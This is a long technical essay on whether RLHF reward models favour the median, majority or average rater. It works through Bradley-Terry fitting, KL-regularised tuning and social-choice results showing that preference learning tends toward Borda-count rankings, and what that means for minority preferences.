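# Whether RLHF optimises for the median human rater, and what happens to minority and unfamiliar preferences

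## How human comparisons train a language model, and the criticism stated as an argument

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, but a likely continuation of a web page is often a poor reply to a question. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and further training then teaches the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

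Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) reported that RLHF had become the primary strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making models more capable and controllable.

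Training on human comparisons is no longer the only kind of training that follows the prediction stage. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert places preference data alongside imitation of good examples and rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passing software test. He says preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Developers cannot write down precisely what people want from a reply in such cases, so they use people's choices as a stand-in. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as central to the method. These are also the cases in which one would expect people to differ.

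### From a choice to a score

In an invented example, a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Answer *a* opens with brief reassurance, then gives six numbered steps. Answer *b* is two short sentences telling the user to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, then wash the shirt as usual. A rater, someone who compares or scores outputs for training, reads both and picks one.

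For InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate sample replies that contractors had written to prompts. This produced the starting model for the later steps, which generated the answers that raters compared. Raters from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and asked raters to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted.

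This process records little of a rater's judgement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the record usually consists of the prompt, the candidate answers, a label for the winner and sometimes an identifier for the rater. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that it omits the reason for the choice, the strength of the preference, and whether the rater was expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good. Raters also cannot ask for something that neither answer offers, so somebody who would have liked a diagram of the shirt still has to choose *a* or *b*.

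The next step is to fit the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers usually make it from a copy of the starting model with a new final layer. To connect its numbers with raters' choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer *a* to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is then

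P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does so by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the data:

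loss = −average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.8, that comparison adds 0.22 to the sum before averaging. If it gave the choice a probability of only 0.2, the comparison adds 1.61, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

Now suppose that 100 raters compare the two answers about the stain, and 80 pick the numbered steps. Call the score gap d. The average loss on this pair is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d works out as σ(d) − 0.8. The slope is zero, and the loss at its lowest, when σ(d) = 0.8. That gives

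d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

So an 80 to 20 split becomes a gap of 1.39 points. A 60 to 40 split would give 0.41, and a 99 to 1 split 4.60.

The calculation ignores who chose what. The gap is 1.39 whether eighty people would always pick the steps and twenty would always pick the two sentences, or all hundred would each pick the steps four times in five. The standard reading of the data assumes the second case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes it as treating disagreement as noise around one fixed underlying preference, which can be measured more precisely with more labels.

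Real data rarely contain a tally as neat as 80 to 20. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, to save money. Disagreement between raters therefore shows up, if at all, as opposite labels on similar pairs, and training fits the network's scores to thousands of such pairs at once. The 80 to 20 example describes what the fit would approach with plenty of data and a flexible enough network.

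### From a score to a tuned model

The last stage changes the language model itself. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is meant to cause some narrowing of behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to repeat it in half of its answers.

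If the algorithm chased the score alone, it would soon leave the region where the score means anything, since the reward model has only learned from answers of the kind that raters saw. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the tuned model differs from the starting model. It is the average, over answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The KL coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. The smaller λ is, the more the reward shapes the tuned model and the further that model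 can move from the starting one.

The objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. The best possible tuned model gives it the probability

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, gather the reward and the penalty into one logarithm. The objective then equals λ log Z(x), which no choice of tuned model can alter, minus λ times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution in the formula. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two coincide.

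In the stain example, suppose the starting model gives the numbered steps 10% of the time and the two sentences the other 90%. At λ = 1, the gap of 1.39 in favour of the steps multiplies their weight by four relative to the other answer. The weights become 0.4 and 0.9, so after normalising, the steps appear 31% of the time. At λ = 0.5, the factor is sixteen and the steps appear 64% of the time. The raters' votes are the same in both cases, but the lower λ penalises departures from the starting model less.

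Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. This is one reason developers approach the solution by trial and adjustment. An actual training run may end before it reaches the solution the formula describes, or may arrive at a different one.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which expresses an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. This lets DPO fit the Bradley-Terry model to raters' choices by adjusting the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how raters choose.

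### The criticism as an argument

People who complain that RLHF serves the typical rater tend to make the point in a sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters disagree with one another, and they are not a sample of the people who use the model.
2. The reward model merges their choices into one score for each answer, by a rule that favours typical preferences.
3. Optimisation pushes the model's outputs toward the top of that score.
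4. So the tuned model behaves as the typical rater would like, at the expense of people who want something else.

In the stain example, a fifth of the raters preferred the two-sentence answer. The share among users may be larger or smaller, because the raters were not a sample of users. The reward model scores the six-step answer 1.39 points higher for every user, because r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the answer. Training therefore makes the six-step answer more common, and users who would have preferred the two-sentence answer get the reassurance and the list more often than before.

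That user can ask for a short answer. The request becomes part of the prompt x, and a rater who sees it would presumably favour the two-sentence answer, so the reward model can learn to favour it too. The criticism therefore applies to preferences that the prompt leaves unstated. There are many of these, however, since few people asking how to save a shirt will first describe how they like answers to be written.

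The effect may also build up over several traits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user with minority tastes in formality, level of detail and communication style, who receives a model that is wrong on all three. If 80% of people are on the majority side of each trait, and the traits are independent, only 51% are on the majority side of all three. With five traits, the figure is 33%. The typical rater in the argument could therefore be a composite whom few people match, although real tastes are surely correlated, which would raise these figures.

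An early statement of the criticism came from developers of the method. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that where raters disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, for example, they suggested giving more weight to raters from that group. They also thought that no training process could align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

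The following year, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) put the point more bluntly in a broad survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that when preferences differ, "the majority wins". *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) went further, presenting a mathematical proof that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. Its example has a majority and a minority group of raters, and training serves the majority and ignores the minority completely. This conclusion is much stronger than the one about undesirable averages, and evidence for the milder claim need not support it.

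In these statements, the fault lies mainly in the merging of raters' preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty used in the optimisation introduces a separate bias. Fixing the merging would require a different reward model, or several, but even a reward model that recorded the 80 to 20 split perfectly would not correct a bias in the optimisation.

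A related but separate complaint is that models lose variety after preference training. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the essayist Gwern's website, describes how their prose begins to sound alike and how they drift into rhyme when a user asks for a poem without it. This doesn't depend on disagreement among raters, since one rater with a fixed taste for rhyme could in principle produce the same drift. Sameness alone is therefore weak evidence that a majority has overridden a minority.

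The argument's conclusion makes two claims, that the model behaves as the typical rater would like and that it does so "at the expense of" others. The first can be true without the second, as when every rater wants the correct sum of two numbers. The second also depends on a comparison. The person who wanted two sentences may be worse off than with the starting model, or only worse off than with a model trained on his or her own choices. Any single model will disappoint somebody by the latter standard, so the useful question there is whether RLHF disappoints more people, or disappoints them more severely, than another method developers could actually use. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which defends RLHF, takes up a version of this question. It grants that developers designed RLHF as if there were "a single representative user", then examines how far the resulting usefulness, averaged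 over all users, falls short of the best attainable.

Critics also disagree on who the typical rater is. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) neutrally describes the ordinary pipeline as one in which developers fit a reward model to pooled judgements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says the preferences are "averaged into one single reward model", Casper and colleagues say the majority wins, and online discussions often refer to the median rater. In the stain example, the average, the majority and the median rater would probably all favour the numbered steps. They can differ when there are more than two answers, or when the minority cares much more than the majority.

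## Median, majority, average or Borda count: which rule the reward model follows

The median rater, the majority, the average and a voting rule called Borda count are four different targets. To tell them apart, suppose rater i gets value, or utility, u_i(a) from answer *a* and picks whichever of two answers has the higher utility.

- The median rule lines raters up by what they want and takes the favourite answer of the rater in the middle.
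- The majority rule takes the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote. Voting theorists call this answer the Condorcet winner, and some groups of voters don't have one.
- The average rule takes the answer with the highest mean utility across raters.
- Borda count ranks each answer by the share of all its pairwise comparisons that it wins, over every rater and every rival answer.

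### Two answers

When raters compare two answers and always pick the one they value more, the claim about the median rater is literally true. For an odd number of raters, let d_i = u_i(a) − u_i(b) be how much more rater i values *a* than *b*. If the median difference is positive, so are all the differences ranked above it, and a majority picks *a*. If the median is negative, a majority picks *b* by the same reasoning.

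The reward model gives the same result as both, since it scores *a* higher exactly when more than half of the raters pick *a*. Borda count also gives this result, because it has only one comparison to tally. In the stain example there are a hundred raters, so the median falls between two of them, and both prefer the numbered steps.

The median here is the median of the differences, which is not the same as comparing median utilities. Say three raters value *a* at 1, 5 and 6, and *b* at 2, 4 and 7. The median utility is 5 for *a* and 4 for *b*, yet the first and third raters pick *b*.

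Average utility can already give a different result from the other three rules. If the 80 raters who want the steps each gain one unit of utility from them and the other 20 each lose ten, the steps win the vote but lower average utility.

The equivalence fails when raters choose noisily, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities. Suppose two raters favour *a* by half a point and a third favours *b* by four points. The first two pick *a* 62% of the time and the third picks it 2% of the time, so *a* wins only 42% of the pooled comparisons. Raters with weak preferences often contradict themselves, so their votes partly cancel out. The reward model will therefore score *b* higher, although the median rater and the majority value *a* more.

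### Black's theorem

With more than two answers, it is not obvious who the median rater is. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black gave two conditions under which the median voter can be clearly identified. The options must lie along a single dimension, such as length. Each voter must also have single-peaked preferences, meaning they have a favourite point on the line and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If both conditions hold and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

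The median voter's favourite, m, wins a majority vote against any option to its left. The median voter prefers m, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further right, because both options are to the left of their favourite and the rival is further away. Together, these voters are more than half. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that m also beats any option to its right.

In the stain example, suppose that five raters' ideal replies are 20, 20, 60, 150 and 300 words long. The 60-word reply beats both the 20-word and the 150-word reply by three votes to two. It is the Condorcet winner even though it is only one rater's first choice.

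Both conditions are hard to meet for text. Replies differ in tone, detail, format and accuracy as well as in length. A rater who prefers either one line or a full treatment to anything in between does not have single-peaked preferences about length. When the conditions fail, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats single-peaked preferences as one way to escape the impossibility results of voting theory.

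However, Black's theorem is about majority votes, so applying it to RLHF also requires the reward model to give the winner of those votes the top score.

### Five raters and three colours

A small example shows that it need not. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people ranking colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

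Blue is the first choice of a majority. It beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is also the Condorcet winner. Borda count ranks red first. Red scores 7, with five wins against green and two against blue. Blue scores 6, with three wins against each rival, and green scores 2.

The Bradley-Terry fit follows Borda count here. Working out the scores that make these choices most probable gives red 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. They imply the following predictions:

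| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |

The scores reverse the result in the last row, putting red above blue, because three scores cannot reproduce all three percentages at once. If red takes 40% against blue, and blue takes 60% against green, the Bradley-Terry formula makes red and green exactly even, but all five people prefer red to green. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) attributes the error to this mismatch. According to the paper, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest reward if pooled preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, but another option may have the highest reward if they do not.

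These raters' tastes fit on a line if the colours are ordered blue, red, green. The three who prefer blue have their peak at the left end and like each colour less as they move right. The other two have their peak at red, in the middle, and like both neighbours less. All five raters are therefore single-peaked. Their favourites in order are blue, blue, blue, red, red, so the median rater wants blue. The literal claim about the median rater therefore fails even in a case that meets all of Black's conditions.

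The result also fits poorly with Casper and colleagues' phrase "the majority wins". Red wins although only two of the five people rank it first, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Blue would need a larger majority to win. If p is the share of people who rank blue first, blue scores 2p out of a possible 2 and red scores 2 − p, so blue wins only if p is more than two thirds.

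If green is removed, blue beats red by three to two and the reward model scores blue higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about blue or red. A voting rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its choice between two options never depends on a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the example to show that RLHF lacks this property.

The dependence can be large. If the list contains eight colours like green, which the red-lovers all rank between red and blue and everyone else ranks at the bottom, blue comes first only if more than 90% of raters prefer it to red. Adding other colours can help blue instead. For example, adding navy to the original three colours gives blue 11 wins and red 9 if the three blue-lovers rank navy just behind blue and the other two raters rank it last. An answer does well when the list contains many answers that nearly everybody considers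 worse versions of it.

### Why the fit reproduces Borda count

The colour example is an instance of a general result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater was following. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, averaged over the hidden context.

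The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that developers draw the pairs for comparison uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and that the reward function can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on the squares of the scores, because without one the best score for an answer that always wins would be infinite.

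It holds because, at the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Raising an answer's score slightly changes the loss at a rate proportional to the wins the scores predict for it minus the wins it actually has, and at the best fit that rate is zero for every answer. In the table above, red's predicted shares of 82% and 58% add up to 140%, as do its actual shares of 100% and 40%.

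W(s) denotes the predicted chance that an answer with score s beats an answer drawn at random from the set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. W is the same function for every answer and rises with s. Each answer's actual win rate equals W at its score, so an answer with a higher win rate has a higher score, and the order of the scores is the Borda order. The penalty on squared scores adds another term that rises with s, so the order is still the Borda order. The theorem determines only this order, not the sizes of the gaps between scores.

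The same argument works if the pairs are not uniform, as long as the two answers in each pair come independently from the same source. The win rate is then weighted, with frequent opponents counting for more. In RLHF, the starting model usually generates the answers that raters compare, so it determines these weights. In the colour example, red wins 40 percentage points more often than blue does against a green opponent, but 10 points less often against a red or blue one. Red therefore scores above blue if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and below it if green makes up less. So two developers with identical raters but different starting models could get opposite rankings of the same two answers.

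*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* includes the KL penalty in its analysis, since nearly every real training run uses one, and finds that Borda count still fails key requirements of voting theory.

### What Borda count rewards

Proposition 3.5 in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper gives the most useful way to think about the rule. The Borda count of answer *a* is the fraction of answers in the set that a rater likes less than *a*, counting ties as half, averaged over all raters. In the colour example, leaving out each colour's comparison with itself, red beats all of its rivals for two people and half of them for three, which averages to 70%. Blue beats all of its rivals for three people and none for two, which averages to 60%.

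RLHF does average across raters, but it averages each rater's percentile rank for an answer, whereas the average rule would use the rater's utility. Percentiles put every rater on the same range, but they also flatten strong preferences. A rater's favourite answer gets the top rank whether the rater considers it vital or only slightly better than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that if a rater's utilities across answers roughly follow a bell curve, the conversion to percentiles is an S-shaped function that compresses very high and very low values.

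The percentile reading explains how Borda count can part company with the other three rules at the same time. Proposition 3.3 comes with a three-answer example, in which raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Answer *a* has by far the highest average. It beats both *b* and *c* by 60% to 40%, and *b* beats *c* by 90% to 10%, so majorities rank the three answers in the same order as the averages. The raters' preferences are single-peaked in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and the median rater's peak is also at *a*. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57 for *a*, 0.60 for *b* and 0.33 for *c*, and the reward model ranks *b* first because no rater ranks it last, even though few love it.

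This is the best support in the theory for the complaint that RLHF makes models bland. It also complicates the complaint that RLHF tramples minorities, because the 40% who dislike *a* do better under Borda count than under majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, lists harms on both sides. The failures it expects include leaving a large group unsatisfied, because averaging dilutes a style the group strongly prefers, and smoothing away rare but important preferences. Both are predicted from the form of the rule, and they call for opposite corrections.

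But Borda count does not protect minorities in general. Suppose 80 raters rank three answers in one order and 20 rank them in the reverse order. The majority's favourite wins 160 of its 200 comparisons, the middle answer wins 100, and the minority's favourite wins 40. How well a minority does depends on how highly other people rank its favourite. They might often rank a minority's preferred colour or reply length second, but they are more likely to rank an answer that meets a need they don't share near the bottom.

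Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the rule in a small simulation. They gave each option a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to every rater. An option at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half of the raters and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed Borda count and departed from the average. The formula implies that an option at 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons, while the option at 1, which has the highest average value, wins 55%, the same as an option at 0.45. The simulation involved no language, so it is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how chatbots behave.

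The learned order can match average utility. Theorem 3.2 requires that the differences between raters' utilities and each answer's average utility be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, plus a technical condition that rules out odd distributions. The utility distributions of any two answers then differ only in their averages, so the answer with the higher average has a better chance of being preferred to any third answer and therefore has the higher Borda count.

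Normally distributed errors of judgement meet this condition, but lasting differences in taste mostly don't. A rater who dislikes long replies will place every long reply below its average, so the deviations are not independent. When one answer divides people and another does not, like *a* and *c* in the table, the deviations do not have the same distribution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the two orders may still agree when it fails, though that can't be relied on. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

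### When each pair has one rater

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this. It proves that when exactly one rater labels each pair, RLHF gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. RLHF then also satisfies pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model returns that ranking. Developers commonly pay for only one label per comparison, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's data, so Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite failing the standard tests of voting theory.

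The contradiction disappears because they define the support for answer *a* over answer *b* as the proportion of recorded comparisons that *a* wins. With one label per pair, that proportion is always 0 or 1, so adding up an answer's shares, as Borda count does, amounts to counting the rivals it defeats. This is Copeland's rule, which always ranks a Condorcet winner first because it defeats every rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem still applies, but Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same order on data of this kind.

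In the result, though, the "majority" on each pair is a single person's label. Suppose that person is drawn afresh from the five colour-rankers for each pair. Red always beats green, and blue beats red and green with probability 0.6 each. The labels then make blue the Condorcet winner 36% of the time and red the winner 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, they form a cycle with no winner. When the labels contain a winner, the reward model returns it, and that winner is red more often than blue, although a majority of the group prefers blue.

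In real training, though, the network fits many similar pairs at once, so the single labels on them can average out. When they do, the network fits something close to the original shares of 100%, 60% and 40%, which give the Borda order. The amount of averaging depends on how much the network pools similar pairs, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem is therefore a limited defence of RLHF, because it guarantees agreement only with the recorded labels, which may not match the preferences of the population that supplied them.

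Two other requirements can still fail under the same assumption. Majority consistency requires that an answer ranked first by more than half of the raters come first. Pareto optimality requires that an answer everyone prefers to another rank above it. The Pareto failure follows from the definitions, because a pair with only one label counts as unanimous. If such labels form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, every possible ranking violates at least one unanimous preference.

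Xiao and colleagues regard the good behaviour of current practice as largely a side effect of saving money on labels. If developers start collecting several labels per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the results. In the colours example, blue would beat red and green, red would beat green, and the reward model would put blue first. This restores the majority's choice by discarding the size of the majority, so 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 both count as a clean win. The criticism that "the majority wins" would therefore be more accurate of this method than of ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if three raters prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that generates only the winner ignores the other two people entirely.

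### When answers share features

The remaining assumption behind the Borda theorem is that each answer can be scored independently of the others. A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from those. Answers with similar features get similar scores, even if raters would judge them differently.

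*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and training chooses the weights. Such a model cannot always match the Borda ranking, because some rankings do not correspond to any set of weights. Theorem 3.1 shows that the fitted ranking can also fail both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, although the paper requires the latter only where some set of weights produces the majority's ranking. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking.

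Their proof uses six answers, three of them near copies of the other three. The following numbers are one way to fill in the construction:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *a′* | 1.99 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *b′* | 0.99 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 80% of raters rank them *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*, and the other 20% rank them *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. All raters prefer *c′* to *c*, but the two groups disagree about every other pair. Some weights would reproduce the majority's full ranking, such as 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second.

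Training instead produces weights of about 0.97 and 0. With those weights, *c* scores 0 and *c′* scores about −0.01, so the reward model ranks *c* above *c′* even though every rater prefers *c′*. To reverse that order, the weight on the second feature would have to be more than twice the weight on the first. But the same two weights also determine the predictions for the twelve pairs that compare an *a*, a *b* and a *c* with one another, and such weights would fit the 80 to 20 split on those pairs less well. This would increase the loss by more than ranking *c* and *c′* correctly would reduce it, because the two are nearly identical.

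The size of the error matters as much as its direction. The proof relies on two answers being near copies, and a gap of one hundredth of a point between them would make almost no difference to a tuned model. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The theorem shows that agreement among all raters does not guarantee that two answers will be ranked correctly, but it does not show how often the ranking is wrong in practice or by how much.

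Judgements about common answers largely determine the weights that the reward model then applies to everything else. A feature that matters in only a few comparisons has little effect on the fit. If raters with a rare preference care about such a feature, their labels could be perfectly consistent and still barely change the score.

The flaw comes from the usual loss, not from weighted sums in general. Ge and colleagues construct a different rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both requirements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* restores both by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss, which is closer to current practice. There is also some dispute about which requirements should apply to reward models. The 2024 paper *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* adapts several of them but finds no clear counterpart for the rule that a majority's first choice must win,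 because a reward model does not elect a single winner.

In Ge and colleagues' analysis, the features are fixed in advance. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask what happens as the features become richer. They split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from answers with identical features, which must share a score even if raters treat them differently. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

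Their example is a circle of three answers, each beating the next by two to one. With a single crude feature, two of the answers look identical, so the reward model predicts an even split between them, although raters split two to one. Adding a second feature makes all three answers distinct. To match the raters, the score gaps around the circle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But score gaps around a circle always add up to zero, so no scores can match all three splits, even though the features now distinguish the answers.

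Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot replies, using features from existing text-encoding models. As the features became more detailed, the loss from failing to tell answers apart fell and the loss from irreconcilable preferences rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A larger reward model may therefore represent the answers better without better representing the people who judged them. The researchers fitted one score to each group of answers that the features could not separate, so their setup differs considerably from a production reward model, in which the features change during training.

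## Strength of preference and the average user

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much the rater cares. This problem appears with only two options, while the one with red, blue and green needed three and the one with near copies needed six.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company whose chatbot helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they prefer replies that include information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gets slightly better replies, while low-income students lose information about how they could afford college.

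The example gives 80% as a possible share of high-income customers but gives no utilities. To illustrate with invented ones, suppose each high-income student loses 1 unit of utility when a reply includes the information, and each low-income student gains 10. Including it then raises average utility by 1.2 (−0.8 + 2). But if everyone always picks the reply they value more, the information wins only 20% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 points below the other content, the same gap as in the stain example.

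A more representative sample of raters would help less than one might hope. With these numbers, including the information raises average utility when low-income students make up more than one in eleven raters (about 9%), but most comparisons favour it only when that share exceeds half. If low-income students were 40% of users, a company that matched its sample to that share would still train the model to omit the information.

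### From the average to the majority

So far these raters never contradict themselves. If their choices are noisy, a strong preference can outweigh several weak ones, as in the earlier example of three raters. How much the strength of a preference matters depends on the choice sharpness β. A rater who values answer *a* more than answer *b* by d units picks *a* with probability σ(βd), so choices have almost no noise when β is high and are close to coin tosses when β is near zero.

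For the Pell Grant numbers, the formula gives the following:

| Choice sharpness β | How often a high-income rater picks the other content | Comparisons the information wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 20.5% |
| No noise | 100% | 20% |

At β = 0.1, the high-income raters have so little at stake that their votes split almost evenly. The low-income raters pick the information 73% of the time, which is enough to give it a majority of all votes. At β = 1, almost all the low-income raters pick it, but the high-income raters also vote more consistently, and they outvote the low-income raters because there are four times as many of them.

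Both ends of the table follow from the shape of the logistic function. Close to zero it is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so σ(βd) ≈ 1/2 + βd/4. Averaging a straight line over raters gives

win rate ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) × average utility difference.

For β = 0.1 and an average difference of 1.2, this approximation gives 53.0%, close to the exact 52.6%. The function flattens far from zero, so when β is large, σ(βd) is almost 1 for every rater who prefers *a* and almost 0 for every rater who prefers *b*. The win rate therefore approaches the share of raters who prefer *a*.

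With two answers, RLHF follows the average when choices are very noisy and the majority when they are not. In this example, the switch happens at a β just above 0.5. With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count. When β is small, the straight-line formula makes this ranking the same as ranking by average utility.

The flat part of the curve also limits how much any rater can contribute to the win rate. At β = 1, a low-income student who gains 10 units from the grant information already picks it 99.995% of the time, so raising the gain to 1,000 units would leave the overall win rate at 41.5%.

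Noise helps the average only when the people with little at stake are the ones who make the mistakes. That is plausible when raters are honestly undecided, but much less so when they are inattentive. If raters sometimes click at random because they are tired or bored, equally often whatever is at stake, their clicks pull the win rate from 20% toward 50% but never past it, so the information still loses.

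### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, work out the average from the same comparisons (Theorem 3.4). For any method that deterministically turns comparisons into scores, there is some population for which the scores rank the answers differently from their average utilities, even with unlimited data from raters who make no mistakes.

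In the Pell Grant example, if low-income students gained 2 units from the information instead of 10, the average change would be −0.4 instead of +1.2. Every rater would still make the same choices, so the method would receive the same data and return the same scores, which can't be right in both cases.

Noise does not remove the obstacle under any nonlinear choice formula, even with only two answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point this out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to training on human feedback. For example, at β = 1 the information wins 41.5% of comparisons in the population above. It would also win 41.5% if every student had the same slight preference against it, worth 0.34 units. The average utility difference is +1.2 in the first population and −0.34 in the second.

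This is partly because each rater gives only one answer. Suppose the company asks every student about the same pair twice, and memory of the first choice does not affect the second. In the population of identical students, about 17% would pick the information both times. In the mixed population, about 26% would, because the low-income students pick it every time. The company could then tell the two populations apart if it recorded which answers came from the same person.

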